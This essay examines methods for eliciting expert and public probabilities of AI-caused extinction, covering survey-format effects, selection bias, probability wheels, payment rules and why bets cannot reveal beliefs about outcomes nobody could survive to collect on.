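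Some of the disagreement does not seem to be about AI. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which have little in common with AI technically. They may see civilization as fragile in general, or they may write larger numbers than other people do when they mean "unlikely". The forecasts alone can't separate these explanations. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

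### From 5% to one in 15 million

The organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he first wondered whether the organizers had learned anything by asking the specialists.

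The team then surveyed the same sample again in a different format. Participants saw ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction by 2100. The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

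Neither set of answers seems to reflect a settled belief. The new median made human extinction by 2100 less likely than a given baby becoming president. At that rate humanity would last more than a billion years on average, which seems implausible for a species that is about 300,000 years old and has nuclear weapons. But people who firmly believed in a 5% risk would not have abandoned that estimate after reading about lightning.

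The design cannot show what caused the change, because the team altered both the units and the examples. Each could plausibly have a large effect. People asked for a percentage tend to think of whole numbers, and most percentages they see in daily life, such as election forecasts, lie between about 5% and 95%. The "one in X" format is familiar from lotteries and makes it easy to give a much smaller probability by adding a zero. The examples showed people how unlikely very rare events are and encouraged them to give extinction a similar probability. The team also asked the same people twice, and some may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answers were too high.

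Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about whether the units or the examples mattered more. One thought a list with several very rare events would have the bigger effect. This reader proposed showing one group the rare examples as percentages and another group fairly common examples, such as rolling a five, as odds. Researchers could measure each effect separately by adding two groups that see no examples, one answering in odds and the other in percentages. They would need to assign different people to each version and ask each person only once.

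Karger says that when the institute's team went back with a list of examples that left out the least likely events, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything here", in which case the experimenter's choice of examples determined the number. Karger acknowledges that they may just have wanted to convey that the risk is very low. Percentages can have the same problem at the high end. He recalls Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, telling a journalist that she had to be an optimist about AI extinction, and then putting the chance at something like 15%.

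An older set of experiments helps to separate the two causes. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three studies in which people estimated the probability of hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected their answers. Some people were shown a set of comparison risks or a risk ladder, which is a list or chart of familiar hazards in order of probability that helps people judge where a new one belongs. Neither aid reduced the effect of the scale or made people's numbers agree better with their ratings on other scales.

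The comparison risks did reduce people's gross overestimates of many rare hazards, while estimates for moderately likely and very likely hazards changed less. So both of the tournament's changes probably contributed to the collapse, and including examples would not have prevented a change of units from affecting the answers.

Statisticians know roughly how many people lightning and bee stings kill, so we can tell that the lower estimates for those hazards were more accurate. Nobody knows whether AI extinction is also a rare event, and experts and superforecasters disagree about exactly that. The smaller shift for likelier hazards suggests that examples do not lower all estimates equally. Someone with solid reasons for 10% might look at the list and stay at 10%. The public's median fell far below its original 5%, which suggests that most people had little basis for their answer.

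### Would experts' answers collapse too?

An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the change of format would affect the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts already had views on the subject, and superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities. The reader who had blamed the units agreed, but replied that the effect on participants could still be large. The public's estimate fell by a factor of a million, so a smaller effect could still mean a fall by a factor of 10,000 for experts and 1,000 for superforecasters. That would take the experts from 3% to about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. The risk would look negligible, and the tournament's best-known disagreement, between these two groups, would disappear.

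The numbers are hypothetical, and there is some evidence against a fall that large. Superforecasters gave AI extinction a probability of 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100, so they can clearly write small percentages when they mean them. But the public sample also gave about 0.001% for 2030, and its estimate for 2100 still collapsed when the wording changed.

Grace and colleagues discuss the same result as a possible problem for their own survey. They think the effect might apply to AI researchers to some degree, though expertise and mathematical training might reduce it. They also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers, which suggests to them that more examples of other risks would not radically lower the answers. This argument is weak, because thinking longer about AI differs from comparing it with lightning and, as they say themselves,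 people may think a lot about the risk because it already worries them.

Testing the odds format on experts or superforecasters would cost little, but the Forecasting Research Institute had not done so as of September 2024, when 80,000 Hours published the interview with Karger. He said that it might. The institute had begun a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast unlikely events. The first few hundred participants were more accurate with some formats than with others, but Karger warned that this might not last. In 2025, the institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as upcoming work.

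Atanasov's project can test question formats without waiting until 2100. Researchers can ask for the probability of dying from a wasp sting or a falling refrigerator in several formats, compare the answers with death records, and use the most accurate format for questions about extinction. This assumes that the format that works best for these measurable risks also works best for AI risk.

### Who chooses to answer

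The groups that researchers have surveyed differ almost as much as the formats do:

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI), 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction by 2100 | 25% |
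| Audience before a talk at Harvard, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

The outcomes differ too, so the table does not isolate the effect of who answered. Still, the ESPAI and Harvard questions had nearly the same wording, and their medians differ about tenfold.

ESPAI has the best claim to represent a defined population, but only 15% of the researchers it reached replied. That rate is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and rates fell to around 10% when the invitation list was very long. They also looked for signs that people with certain opinions were more likely to reply, and found none that would change the results much.

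On the direct extinction question where the fewest respondents gave at least a 10% chance, the share was still 41%. If researchers who held that view were twice as likely to take part as other researchers, the true share in the field would be roughly 26%. That is a substantial correction, but about a quarter of AI researchers would still give extinction a probability that most industries would find intolerable.

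The XPT's experts were a much less representative group. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which counts human extinction among its main concerns, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suggested that spending months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is an odd choice for a specialist with a full-time job, and that those who did so may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that the world could end. For superforecasters, tournaments are a familiar hobby. The organizers could have tested this explanation with a personality questionnaire, or by recruiting academics from unrelated fields and giving them the same months of work.

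Selection bias is most obvious among people who work on AI safety. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, agreed to share their survey answers. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged over at least two orders of magnitude. People who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to spend a career on it, so a high median from this group tells us little new. But these people have also thought about the question more than almost anyone, and excluding them would not remove the bias.

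AI researchers have chosen their careers too. As Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a person who believed that AI would probably kill everyone might well have avoided the field. Their own survey is the clearest example of a self-selected audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him on stage and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed a survey both before and after the event.

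Before Soares spoke, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. People who attend an evening event for a book with that title are not a representative sample of any wider group. But Kestin and Soares had also changed ESPAI's question in ways that probably raised the answers. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which removes the chance that governments step in. They also replaced the blank box with seven ranges. The lowest was "Under 5%", which would have included nearly half of ESPAI's respondents and left no way to report a risk as small as one in a million. The middle option was "roughly a coin flip".

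After the event, the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares use the midpoints to count this as a rise from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose by only about six points and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median jumped because the ranges are 20 points wide and the middle answer moved up one range.

After the hour-long talk, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject gave a higher probability, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the talk mostly raised the estimates of those who knew least, and it also made them more confident. Some may have given a higher number out of politeness, although the poll was anonymous.

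In ESPAI, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which also surveyed AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. People who know the arguments may be more worried because the arguments are good. They may also have looked up the arguments because they were already worried, or have heard them mainly from people like Soares. Surveys that ask once can't separate these explanations, but an experiment could if it gave a random half of a group of AI researchers the best arguments on both sides before asking everyone for a probability.

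Using language models as stand-ins for human respondents, as some researchers do, would hide most of this disagreement. On November 6, 2026, Kauk put ESPAI's general question to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. About a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasts, so the models are probably repeating a blend of what people have published, and their agreement is no evidence that the risk is about 10%. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, from 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13% for one at the expensive end.

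For his human comparison, Kauk still used the ESPAI answers from October 2023. The 2026 expert surveys by MIT and LEAP define catastrophe differently, so we can't tell from them whether ESPAI's 5% has changed after three years of rapid progress. Surveyors could find out by asking a new sample of published researchers the 2023 question, and could give a random half of them the "1 in X" format at almost no extra cost.

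## How does an equivalent bet work, and does it make probabilities more accurate?

Some members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk that fell sharply when researchers changed the answer format. Some of these people probably had a rough sense of the danger but no good way to turn it into a number. An equivalent bet doesn't require experts to do that. The expert chooses between two ways of winning the same prize, and an interviewer works out the probability from those choices.

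### Choosing between a robot and a wheel

The interviewer first needs an event that anyone could check afterwards. Suppose the event is a robot assembling a flat-pack wardrobe before January 1, 2030, using only the printed instructions, with no human help and no earlier experience of that wardrobe model. An AI researcher puts the chance at 10%.

The interviewer then brings out a probability wheel, which *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) describes as a disk with an orange sector, a blue sector and a fixed pointer. The interviewer can adjust the size of the orange sector. The researcher chooses between winning $100 if the robot succeeds and winning $100 if the pointer stops on orange. The interviewer promises to pay either prize on the same day in January 2030, because the researcher might otherwise pick the wheel just to get the money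 sooner.

The manual recommends opening with two easy choices, one with an orange sector that is much too small and one with a sector that is much too large, and then closing in. The session might go like this:

| Orange sector | Her choice | Her probability for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Robot | Above 2% |
| 60% | Wheel | Below 60% |
| 10% | Robot | Above 10% |
| 30% | Wheel | Below 30% |
| 15% | Robot | Above 15% |
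| 20% | No preference | About 20% |

If she had really believed 10%, she would have had no preference at the third step. She may have said 10% to mean "unlikely", or because she didn't want to sound as if she were promoting robots. The interviewer points out the conflict and asks which number she stands by, because the bet can't determine that.

The manual includes a sample interview, closely based on a real one, in which the wheel changes an answer in the opposite direction. A marketing man first gives a 10% chance that a new machine will sell more than 3,000 units a year. Later, his choices on the wheel imply a 5% chance of selling more than 2,500. These answers are inconsistent, because any year with sales above 3,000 also has sales above 2,500. When the interviewer asks him to choose between a bet on the wheel with a 5% chance of winning and a bet on sales above 3,000, he chooses the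 wheel and agrees that his first answer was too high.

The interviewer can also use the wheel to check a range. Suppose the researcher says she is 90% sure that the first robot to manage this will do so between 2028 and 2033. The interviewer sets the wheel to 90% orange and lets her choose between winning $100 if the date falls in her range and winning $100 if the wheel lands on orange. If she chooses the wheel, she is less than 90% sure of her range and should widen it. She tries 2027 to 2045 and now prefers to bet on her range, so it is too wide. At 2027 to 2040 she has no preference and stops. She would lose a bet on this range if the first such robot arrived after 2040 or never arrived.

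This check holds the wheel fixed and adjusts the dates. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* found that the reverse works slightly better, so the interviewer could instead ask about 2033, then 2040, then 2028, and find the matching orange sector for each.

### Why indifference gives the probability

Let p be the researcher's probability that the robot succeeds and w the orange share of the wheel. Let u(win) be how much she values her situation with the prize and u(nothing) how much she values it without. Her two options are worth:

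- Robot: p × u(win) + (1 − p) × u(nothing)
- Wheel: w × u(win) + (1 − w) × u(nothing)

If she has no preference between the two bets, their expected utilities are equal. Subtracting one from the other gives (p − w) × (u(win) − u(nothing)) = 0. She would rather have the money than not, so the second bracket isn't zero, and p must equal w.

Her attitude to risk affects only the second bracket, so it drops out. It would matter if the interviewer instead asked how much she would pay for a ticket worth $100 if the robot succeeds. A cautious person who thinks the robot has a 20% chance of success might pay only $15, and the interviewer would wrongly conclude that she thinks the chance is 15%.

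The derivation rests on two assumptions. The first is that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. This is reasonable for a robot and a wardrobe, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to collect the prize. The second is that she cares only about her chance of winning, not whether it comes from a wheel or from events in her own field. Psychologists have found that this second assumption often fails.

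Stael von Holstein and Matheson find the wheel most useful between 10% and 90%, because people can't easily tell one thin sector from another. For rarer events they suggest familiar comparisons, such as ten heads in a row (about 1 in 1,000) or a royal flush in poker, which they put at roughly 1 in 65,000. That is the chance of being dealt any straight flush, and a royal flush is ten times rarer. If professional probability interviewers can make this mistake, an expert who compares AI risk with a poker hand may easily be wrong by a similar factor.

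### From Stanford to Hubbard

The idea of measuring a belief by the bets a person would accept goes back to an essay by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, published in 1931. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes how a group at Stanford Research Institute used such methods to interview experts for business and government decisions. The management consultant Douglas Hubbard brought the wheel to a wider audience in his 2007 book *How to Measure Anything*, where he called it the "equivalent bet test". *Improve Your Estimations with the Equivalent Bet Test* (Martin-Vegue) traces this history and recommends the test to people who estimate the risk of cyberattacks.

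The Stanford analysts used the wheel mainly to measure what an expert already believed, with a trained interviewer present. Hubbard instead teaches the bet as a habit that makes people better estimators, which they can practice in their heads whenever they give a range. He claims that even pretending to bet improves people's ability to judge odds, and that betting real money works only slightly better.

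Hubbard has trained many people, so his experience carries some weight, but his company sells the training. His trainees also take quizzes and see how often they were right, so it is hard to credit any improvement to the bets alone. Martin-Vegue writes that the equivalent bet test, along with other aids, can measurably improve risk forecasts, but he gives no measurements and doesn't separate the test's effect from that of the other aids.

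One of his stories does show a weakness in the test. He offered to buy a friend lunch if the true length of a Chevrolet Suburban fell within the friend's 90% range, and the friend said it was between 1 foot and 50 feet. Letting the friend choose between betting on that range and spinning a wheel with a 90% chance of winning would show that the range is far too wide, since he would obviously keep his range. The test helps people who are already trying to be honest, but it gives someone who mainly wants a free lunch no reason to narrow the range.

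### A test of pretend bets

*Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Ferretti, Guney and colleagues, 2016) examines whether imaginary bets make people's ranges wider. In the study, 110 students in Turin estimated ten quantities, such as the area of Italy and the expected rise in sea level over the next century. For each one, they gave the lowest and highest possible values and described how likely the values in between were.

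The researchers randomly assigned the students to one of two remedies. In the betting groups, students imagined paying €100 if the truth was below their lower limit and receiving €1 if it was not. They then considered the same bet on their upper limit. Anyone who refused a bet had to move that limit outward. The other groups tried to think of reasons why the truth might lie beyond each limit, and moved the limit if they found one.

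Neither the bets nor looking for counterarguments worked well. The analysis covered 824 pairs of before-and-after estimates, excluding one confusing question and answers that made no sense. The truth fell outside the students' 90% ranges about half the time, instead of the expected 10%. Students changed a limit in about a third of cases, and did so significantly less often when they faced bets than when they looked for counterarguments. The betting groups also ended up with slightly more ranges that missed the truth, though that difference could be due to chance.

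Most students accepted the bets, even though risking €100 to win €1 makes sense only for someone who is more than 99% sure. They had just said that they were absolutely sure of their limits, and a bet makes people consult the same belief again, whereas a request for counterarguments makes them look for something new. It probably also mattered that nobody was going to lose €100.

This did not test the equivalent bet itself, because there was no wheel and the sums at stake were unequal. The last part of the experiment came closer. The researchers asked students which side of their middle estimate they would rather bet on. A middle estimate should be as likely to be too high as too low, but in 395 of the 824 cases students preferred one side, so their estimate did not match their own belief.

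They then adjusted the estimate until they had no preference. The adjustment moved it closer to the truth in 201 cases and further away in 153, and made no difference in the rest. All the gain came from students who had named the middle value themselves: 106 of their estimates moved closer and 57 moved further away. When the researchers had calculated the middle value from the students' probabilities, 95 moved closer and 96 moved further away. A bet can therefore show that a person's stated number doesn't match their belief, but the belief may be only a little more accurate than the number.

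### Paying for honest answers

Economists fix the burrito problem with a payment rule called matching probabilities. The person states the chance of winning at which they would be indifferent between a bet on the event and a lottery with the same prize. A computer then draws a number from 0 to 100. If the number is no higher than the stated chance, the person keeps the bet. If it is higher, they get a lottery ticket with the drawn chance of winning.

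The researcher cannot gain by lying, as Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014) show in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*. Suppose she believes 20% but says 10%. If the computer draws 15, she gets a 15% ticket instead of keeping a bet that she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 30% and the computer draws 25, she keeps her 20% bet instead of getting a 25% ticket. If the draw doesn't fall between what she believes and what she says, the lie makes no difference.

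Massoni and colleagues also report the best evidence for the method. They showed 113 people in Paris two circles of dots for less than a second and asked which had more dots and how confident they were. One group gave an unpaid rating from 0 to 100, another chose among payments based on squared error, and a third used matching probabilities. Confidence reported through matching probabilities came closest to the level that a model of perception predicts from each person's performance.

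The unpaid group was at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers had told its members they could use the scale however they liked, as long as higher numbers meant more confidence. A survey that asks AI experts for a probability already gives stricter instructions.

Burdea and Woon (2021) make a fairer comparison for surveys in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*. They recruited 470 people online and paid some of them 20 cents for each set of questions, whatever they answered. Others could win 40 cents under matching probabilities or under a second rule, binarized scoring. On questions with known answers, such as the chance that a die would show a given result, average accuracy was the same in all three groups.

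Matching probabilities was also the hardest rule to follow. Participants correctly answered 47% of the questions about how it worked on the first try, compared with 72% for the flat fee and 73% for binarized scoring. The questions differed between the rules, but participants also rated matching probabilities the most difficult.

Payment did make less educated participants more accurate on the questions with known probabilities, and it reduced the number of people who said exactly 50% on questions about facts and about other people's knowledge. An answer of 50% often means "no idea", so this might matter for AI surveys. But in Burdea and Woon's summary of earlier laboratory studies, which is much like their own result, paid answers predict people's later behavior better than unpaid ones do but are no closer to the truth.

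### When people see the payoffs

Binarized scoring has become popular with economists because it should work for anyone who wants the best chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. If a person states a probability q, they win the prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. In both cases, the chance of winning is one minus the squared error used in the Brier score, so a better score means a better chance of winning.

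Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to the binarized scoring rule as the theory predicts. Students saw a red urn and a blue urn, were told the chance that the experimenters had picked the red one, and were asked to report that chance, with a possible prize of $8. Because they already knew the chance, any other answer was a misreport.

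For someone who knows that the chance of red is 80%, the payoffs look like this:

| Stated chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |

Honesty gives only a slightly better overall chance of winning. Saying 70% instead of the true 80% lowers that chance by 5 points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 points if it is blue. This can look worthwhile to someone who forgets that red is four times as likely. Students who saw such figures often misreported, and their answers moved toward 50%. When the experimenters kept the payment rule but hid the figures, misreports fell sharply and answers no longer moved toward 50%. In another group, students started out honest but misreported more often as feedback after each round showed them the payoffs.

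This can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When they hid the payoffs, they found, like the original study, that men were more overconfident and that this helped explain why they entered more often. When they showed the payoffs, the confidence gap disappeared.

The one replication on record is too small to confirm or undermine the original finding. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a version in which people at a conference would predict the results of the UK National Lottery. The plan was to recruit 140 participants, but the final sample was eight, and the registry entry lists no results.

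Most answers to questions about AI extinction are far below 50%, so a pull toward the middle would raise them. The penalty for the resulting error is also very small. Under binarized scoring, a misreport lowers the chance of winning by the square of the error, and under matching probabilities by half of that. Someone who believes 0.4% and says 3%, roughly the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts in the XPT, would give up about 7 cents in expected winnings on a $100 prize under the first rule and 3 or 4 cents under the second. Even if people could collect the prize, neither rule would give them much reason to think hard about whether they mean 0.4% or 3%.

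### People like to bet on what they know

Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, tested whether people care where their chance of winning comes from. In one experiment, 23 students who considered themselves knowledgeable about either politics or football, but not both, predicted 20 political results and 20 football games and gave a probability for each prediction. Heath and Tversky then offered them sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning: one on a prediction in the student's strong subject, one on a prediction in the weak subject, and one on drawing a numbered chip from a box.

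A person who cared only about the chance of winning would not mind which bet they got. The students ranked the bet on their strong subject first in 192 of 345 sets. However, bets on the strong subject would have won only 60% of the time, compared with 64% for bets on the weak subject and 69% for bets on chance. The students were overconfident in both subjects, and more so in the one they knew well.

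Heath and Tversky explain this in terms of credit and blame. An expert who wins a bet can take credit for knowing the subject, and one who loses can call the result an upset. Someone who bets on an unfamiliar subject gets little credit for winning and looks ignorant after losing.

In another of their experiments, the range check would have made people's ranges worse. They asked 93 people for 80% ranges for quantities such as the driving distance from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Each person could then bet on their own range or on a lottery with an 80% chance of winning. Most bet on their range, but those bets paid off only 69% of the time, so the ranges were too narrow. Martin-Vegue's rule would have treated the same bets as a sign that the ranges were too wide, and anyone who followed it would have narrowed them further.

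In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020) measured how much a preference for betting on oneself distorts a stated probability. They asked people how likely they were to score in the top half on a task. One version used ordinary matching probabilities, in which people chose between a bet on their own performance and a lottery. In the other, both options were bets on their own performance, on two different tasks, so the preference could not favor either option.

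The average answer was 54% with the second version, slightly above the 50% that could have been correct for the group as a whole. Answers were 18% higher with the lottery version, which would put the average at about 64%. Benoît and colleagues calculate that at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence came from motives other than money.

They model the effect by adding an extra satisfaction, c, to a prize that people win through their own performance. If the prize is worth 1, a bet on oneself with a true belief of p is worth p × (1 + c), while the wheel is worth w. The person is therefore indifferent when w = p × (1 + c), and an 18% exaggeration corresponds to c = 0.18. In a second experiment, people disliked betting that they had done badly, so c was negative for those bets.

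### AI experts betting on AI

An AI researcher who bets on an AI milestone is betting on their own field, so the second assumption is in doubt. If the 18% premium applied, a researcher who believed 10% would stop the wheel at about 12%, and one who believed 50% would stop it at 59%. But the premium for betting on a familiar subject may be smaller than the one for betting on oneself. Heath and Tversky asked people to price bets with a $15 prize, and the average was $7.12 for propositions on familiar subjects and $7 for a coin toss, a difference of about 2%. Either way, the error is small compared with the effects of wording.

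The direction of the bias is also uncertain for unlikely events. In one of Heath and Tversky's experiments, people choosing between a lottery and a bet that their own answer was wrong took the bet only 40.5% of the time. An expert who thinks a milestone is 10% likely may feel that betting on it means betting against their own judgment, and so stop the wheel too low.

Interviewers can check for both problems by using the wheel twice, once for the event and once for its opposite. Suppose an expert stops at 35% for a milestone being reached and at 83% for it not being reached. The two should add up to 100% but total 118%, so the expert values bets on AI about 18% more than bets on the wheel. Dividing 35 by 118 gives a corrected estimate of 30%. If the expert enjoyed only the bet against the milestone and gave an unbiased 30% for reaching it, the same correction would give 27%, which is still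 close to 30%. Interviewers can't easily copy Benoît and colleagues' solution of making both options bets on the expert's field, because nobody has a second AI event with a known probability.

The premium matters more for ranges. With a premium of 18%, an expert would be indifferent between a 90% wheel and a range that they were only 76% sure of. By their own estimate, that range would miss about a quarter of the time, and it would miss more often if they were also overconfident. When an interviewer asks for a range of AI dates, an expert who prefers the wheel has almost certainly given too narrow a range. An expert who prefers their own range may just like betting on AI, so the interviewer shouldn't ask them to narrow it.

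Experts who work at AI companies may also have their own reasons to want a high or low number. The marketing man in the 1978 interview did not like betting on low sales because he wanted his bosses to approve the project. The interviewer asked him to imagine he had moved to another part of the company and was only watching. The same request might help an AI researcher whose employer needs investors, or one who hopes a high number will bring regulation. Bets alone won't remove such motives, particularly when the prize is imaginary and the number will appear in the press.

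Real prizes create a different problem when the expert can influence the event. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) gives the example of a student who can earn money by predicting how much their score will improve during a test. The student can do badly on the first half on purpose to make a prediction of improvement come true. The paper's remedy is to keep the payment for the prediction small compared with the payment for the test. A $100 prize is so small next to an AI researcher's salary that it would hardly persuade anyone to delay a robotics project. A much larger prize might affect something easier to control, such as whether a company publishes a benchmark result in December or January.

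None of the experiments described here used AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute could soon run a test with AI experts, because LEAP already asks its panel questions that resolve within months. It could ask a random half of the panel the usual question and show the other half a wheel on screen, once for the event and once for its opposite, then compare the two groups' Brier scores. The test would need many questions to detect a small improvement, and it should leave out very unlikely events, because the wheel works poorly for them. The institute should also tell the experts that honest answers give them the best chance of winning, without showing them a table of payoffs.

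## Can a bet on catastrophe reveal a belief if nobody could collect?

The equivalent bet on the robot and the wardrobe fails if the interviewer replaces the robot with human extinction. The researcher then chooses between winning $100 if AI kills everyone within ten years and winning $100 if the pointer stops on orange. She could never spend the winnings from the first bet, so she should choose the wheel however thin its orange sector is. The interviewer would conclude that she thinks extinction is impossible.

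### How the value of the prize changes the answer

Extinction is the extreme case of a more general problem. Let p be the researcher's probability for some event. Let a be how much the prize would add to her life if the event happens, and b how much it would add if it does not. The bet on the event is worth p × a to her. The wheel can pay out in either world, so with an orange share of q it is worth q × (pa + (1 − p)b). She has no preference when the two are equal, which happens at

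q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The result is simpler in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × a / b

The odds on the wheel are her true odds multiplied by a/b, where a is the prize's value to her if the event happens and b is its value if it doesn't. If she thinks the event has a 10% chance, her odds are 1 to 9. If the prize would be worth a tenth as much after the event, the wheel shows odds of 1 to 90, or about 1.1%. If the prize would be worth nothing after the event, the wheel shows zero whatever she believes.

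| Her real probability | Wheel if a/b = 1 | Wheel if a/b = 0.5 | Wheel if a/b = 0.1 | Wheel if a/b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

An expert whose wheel stops at about 1% could believe the probability of the event is 1%, 10% or 50%. The event's severity does not appear in the formula, because she would face the event whichever bet she chose, so only the difference the prize makes to her counts.

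The size of the error therefore depends on the definition of catastrophe. In LEAP's definition, a tenth of humanity dies. If the researcher has a 90% chance of surviving and money keeps its value, a/b is 0.9 and a belief of 10% is measured as 9.1%. That error is small compared with the effects of wording. It is much larger if the catastrophe also destroys the banks. Nobody can say what $100 would be worth after a permanent loss of human control over the future.

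Using the wheel twice, once for the event and once for its opposite, detects people who enjoy betting on their own field. It does not detect the distortion from a prize that nobody could collect, because if the answer for the event is q, the answer for its opposite is exactly 1 − q. The two answers add up to 100% and look consistent.

Payment rules based on matching probabilities or squared error have the same flaw and lead to the same formula. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The employee can collect only if the firm survives, so the employee earns the most by answering zero. Lehmann also points out that a payment rule still works if researchers check only a few answers, since a small chance of payment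 shrinks every expected reward by the same factor. That holds only if the chance of a check doesn't depend on the outcome, but researchers can check answers about extinction only if it doesn't happen.

Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in 1988 that an expert's other stakes in an event affect the probabilities that bets and scoring payments elicit. For example, an engineer with shares in an AI company may be rich if a milestone arrives early. Another $100 would then matter little to them, so their bets would understate the chance of the milestone.

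Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Kadane went further in 1990, using exchange rates. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen next year, and a person is indifferent between winning a dollar if the rate is 100 and winning a dollar if it is 150. If dollars are equally valuable to them in both cases, they think the two rates are equally likely. But those prizes are also worth 100 yen in the first case and 150 yen in the second. If yen are equally valuable to them in both cases instead, they think the first rate has a probability of 60%. We can't tell from the person's choices which currency to treat as constant, so choices alone don't determine the probability.

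Benoît and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra among the work showing that it can be impossible to infer beliefs from bets if the value of a prize may vary with the outcome in any way. They say Karni made progress on some special cases in 1999. Extinction is not a promising case, since no prize would have value after it.

All this applies to probabilities that researchers infer from bets. Hubinger and the ESPAI respondents stated their probabilities directly, so the formula gives no reason to think that Hubinger's 10% or the survey answers are too low.

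### Dates for very capable AI

Even without a catastrophe, AI could distort these bets by changing the value of money. If AI makes goods extremely cheap, $100 may add very little to anyone's life, and an expert who bets on AGI by 2040 could win only a nearly worthless prize. An expert who thinks AGI by 2040 is 50% likely, but would value the money half as much afterwards, would treat the bet as equal to a 33% chance on the wheel.

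Suppose someone is sure that AGI will arrive this century and shares the median expert's dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey: 25% likely by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. They choose between a bet that AGI arrives by a given year and a wheel with a 50% chance of the same prize, and the year is adjusted until they have no preference. If money would be worth half as much after AGI, they stop at the year by which they think AGI is two-thirds likely, which is about 2060. The bets therefore put their median date ten years later than the one they believe.

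The error could also run the other way. If machines do most of the work and wages collapse, each dollar may matter more to people with no savings. An expert who expects money to be worth twice as much after AGI would stop at the year by which they think AGI is one-third likely, around 2043. An interviewer would have to ask experts what they expect of the economy before using bets to estimate when they expect AGI, and would then be correcting one speculative answer with another.

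### Asking without a prize

The simplest fix is to drop the money. The interviewer asks which is more likely, that AI kills everyone by 2100 or that the pointer stops on orange, and adjusts the orange sector until the researcher can't choose. Neither a nor b affects the comparison, so the orange share is her probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on such comparisons in the 1930s.

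Without a real payout, an expert has no reason beyond her own conscience to be careful or honest. This drawback appears modest, since payment did not improve average accuracy on questions with known answers in Burdea and Woon's online experiment. It is smaller still for extinction, because a prize that nobody can collect gives her no reason to be honest either.

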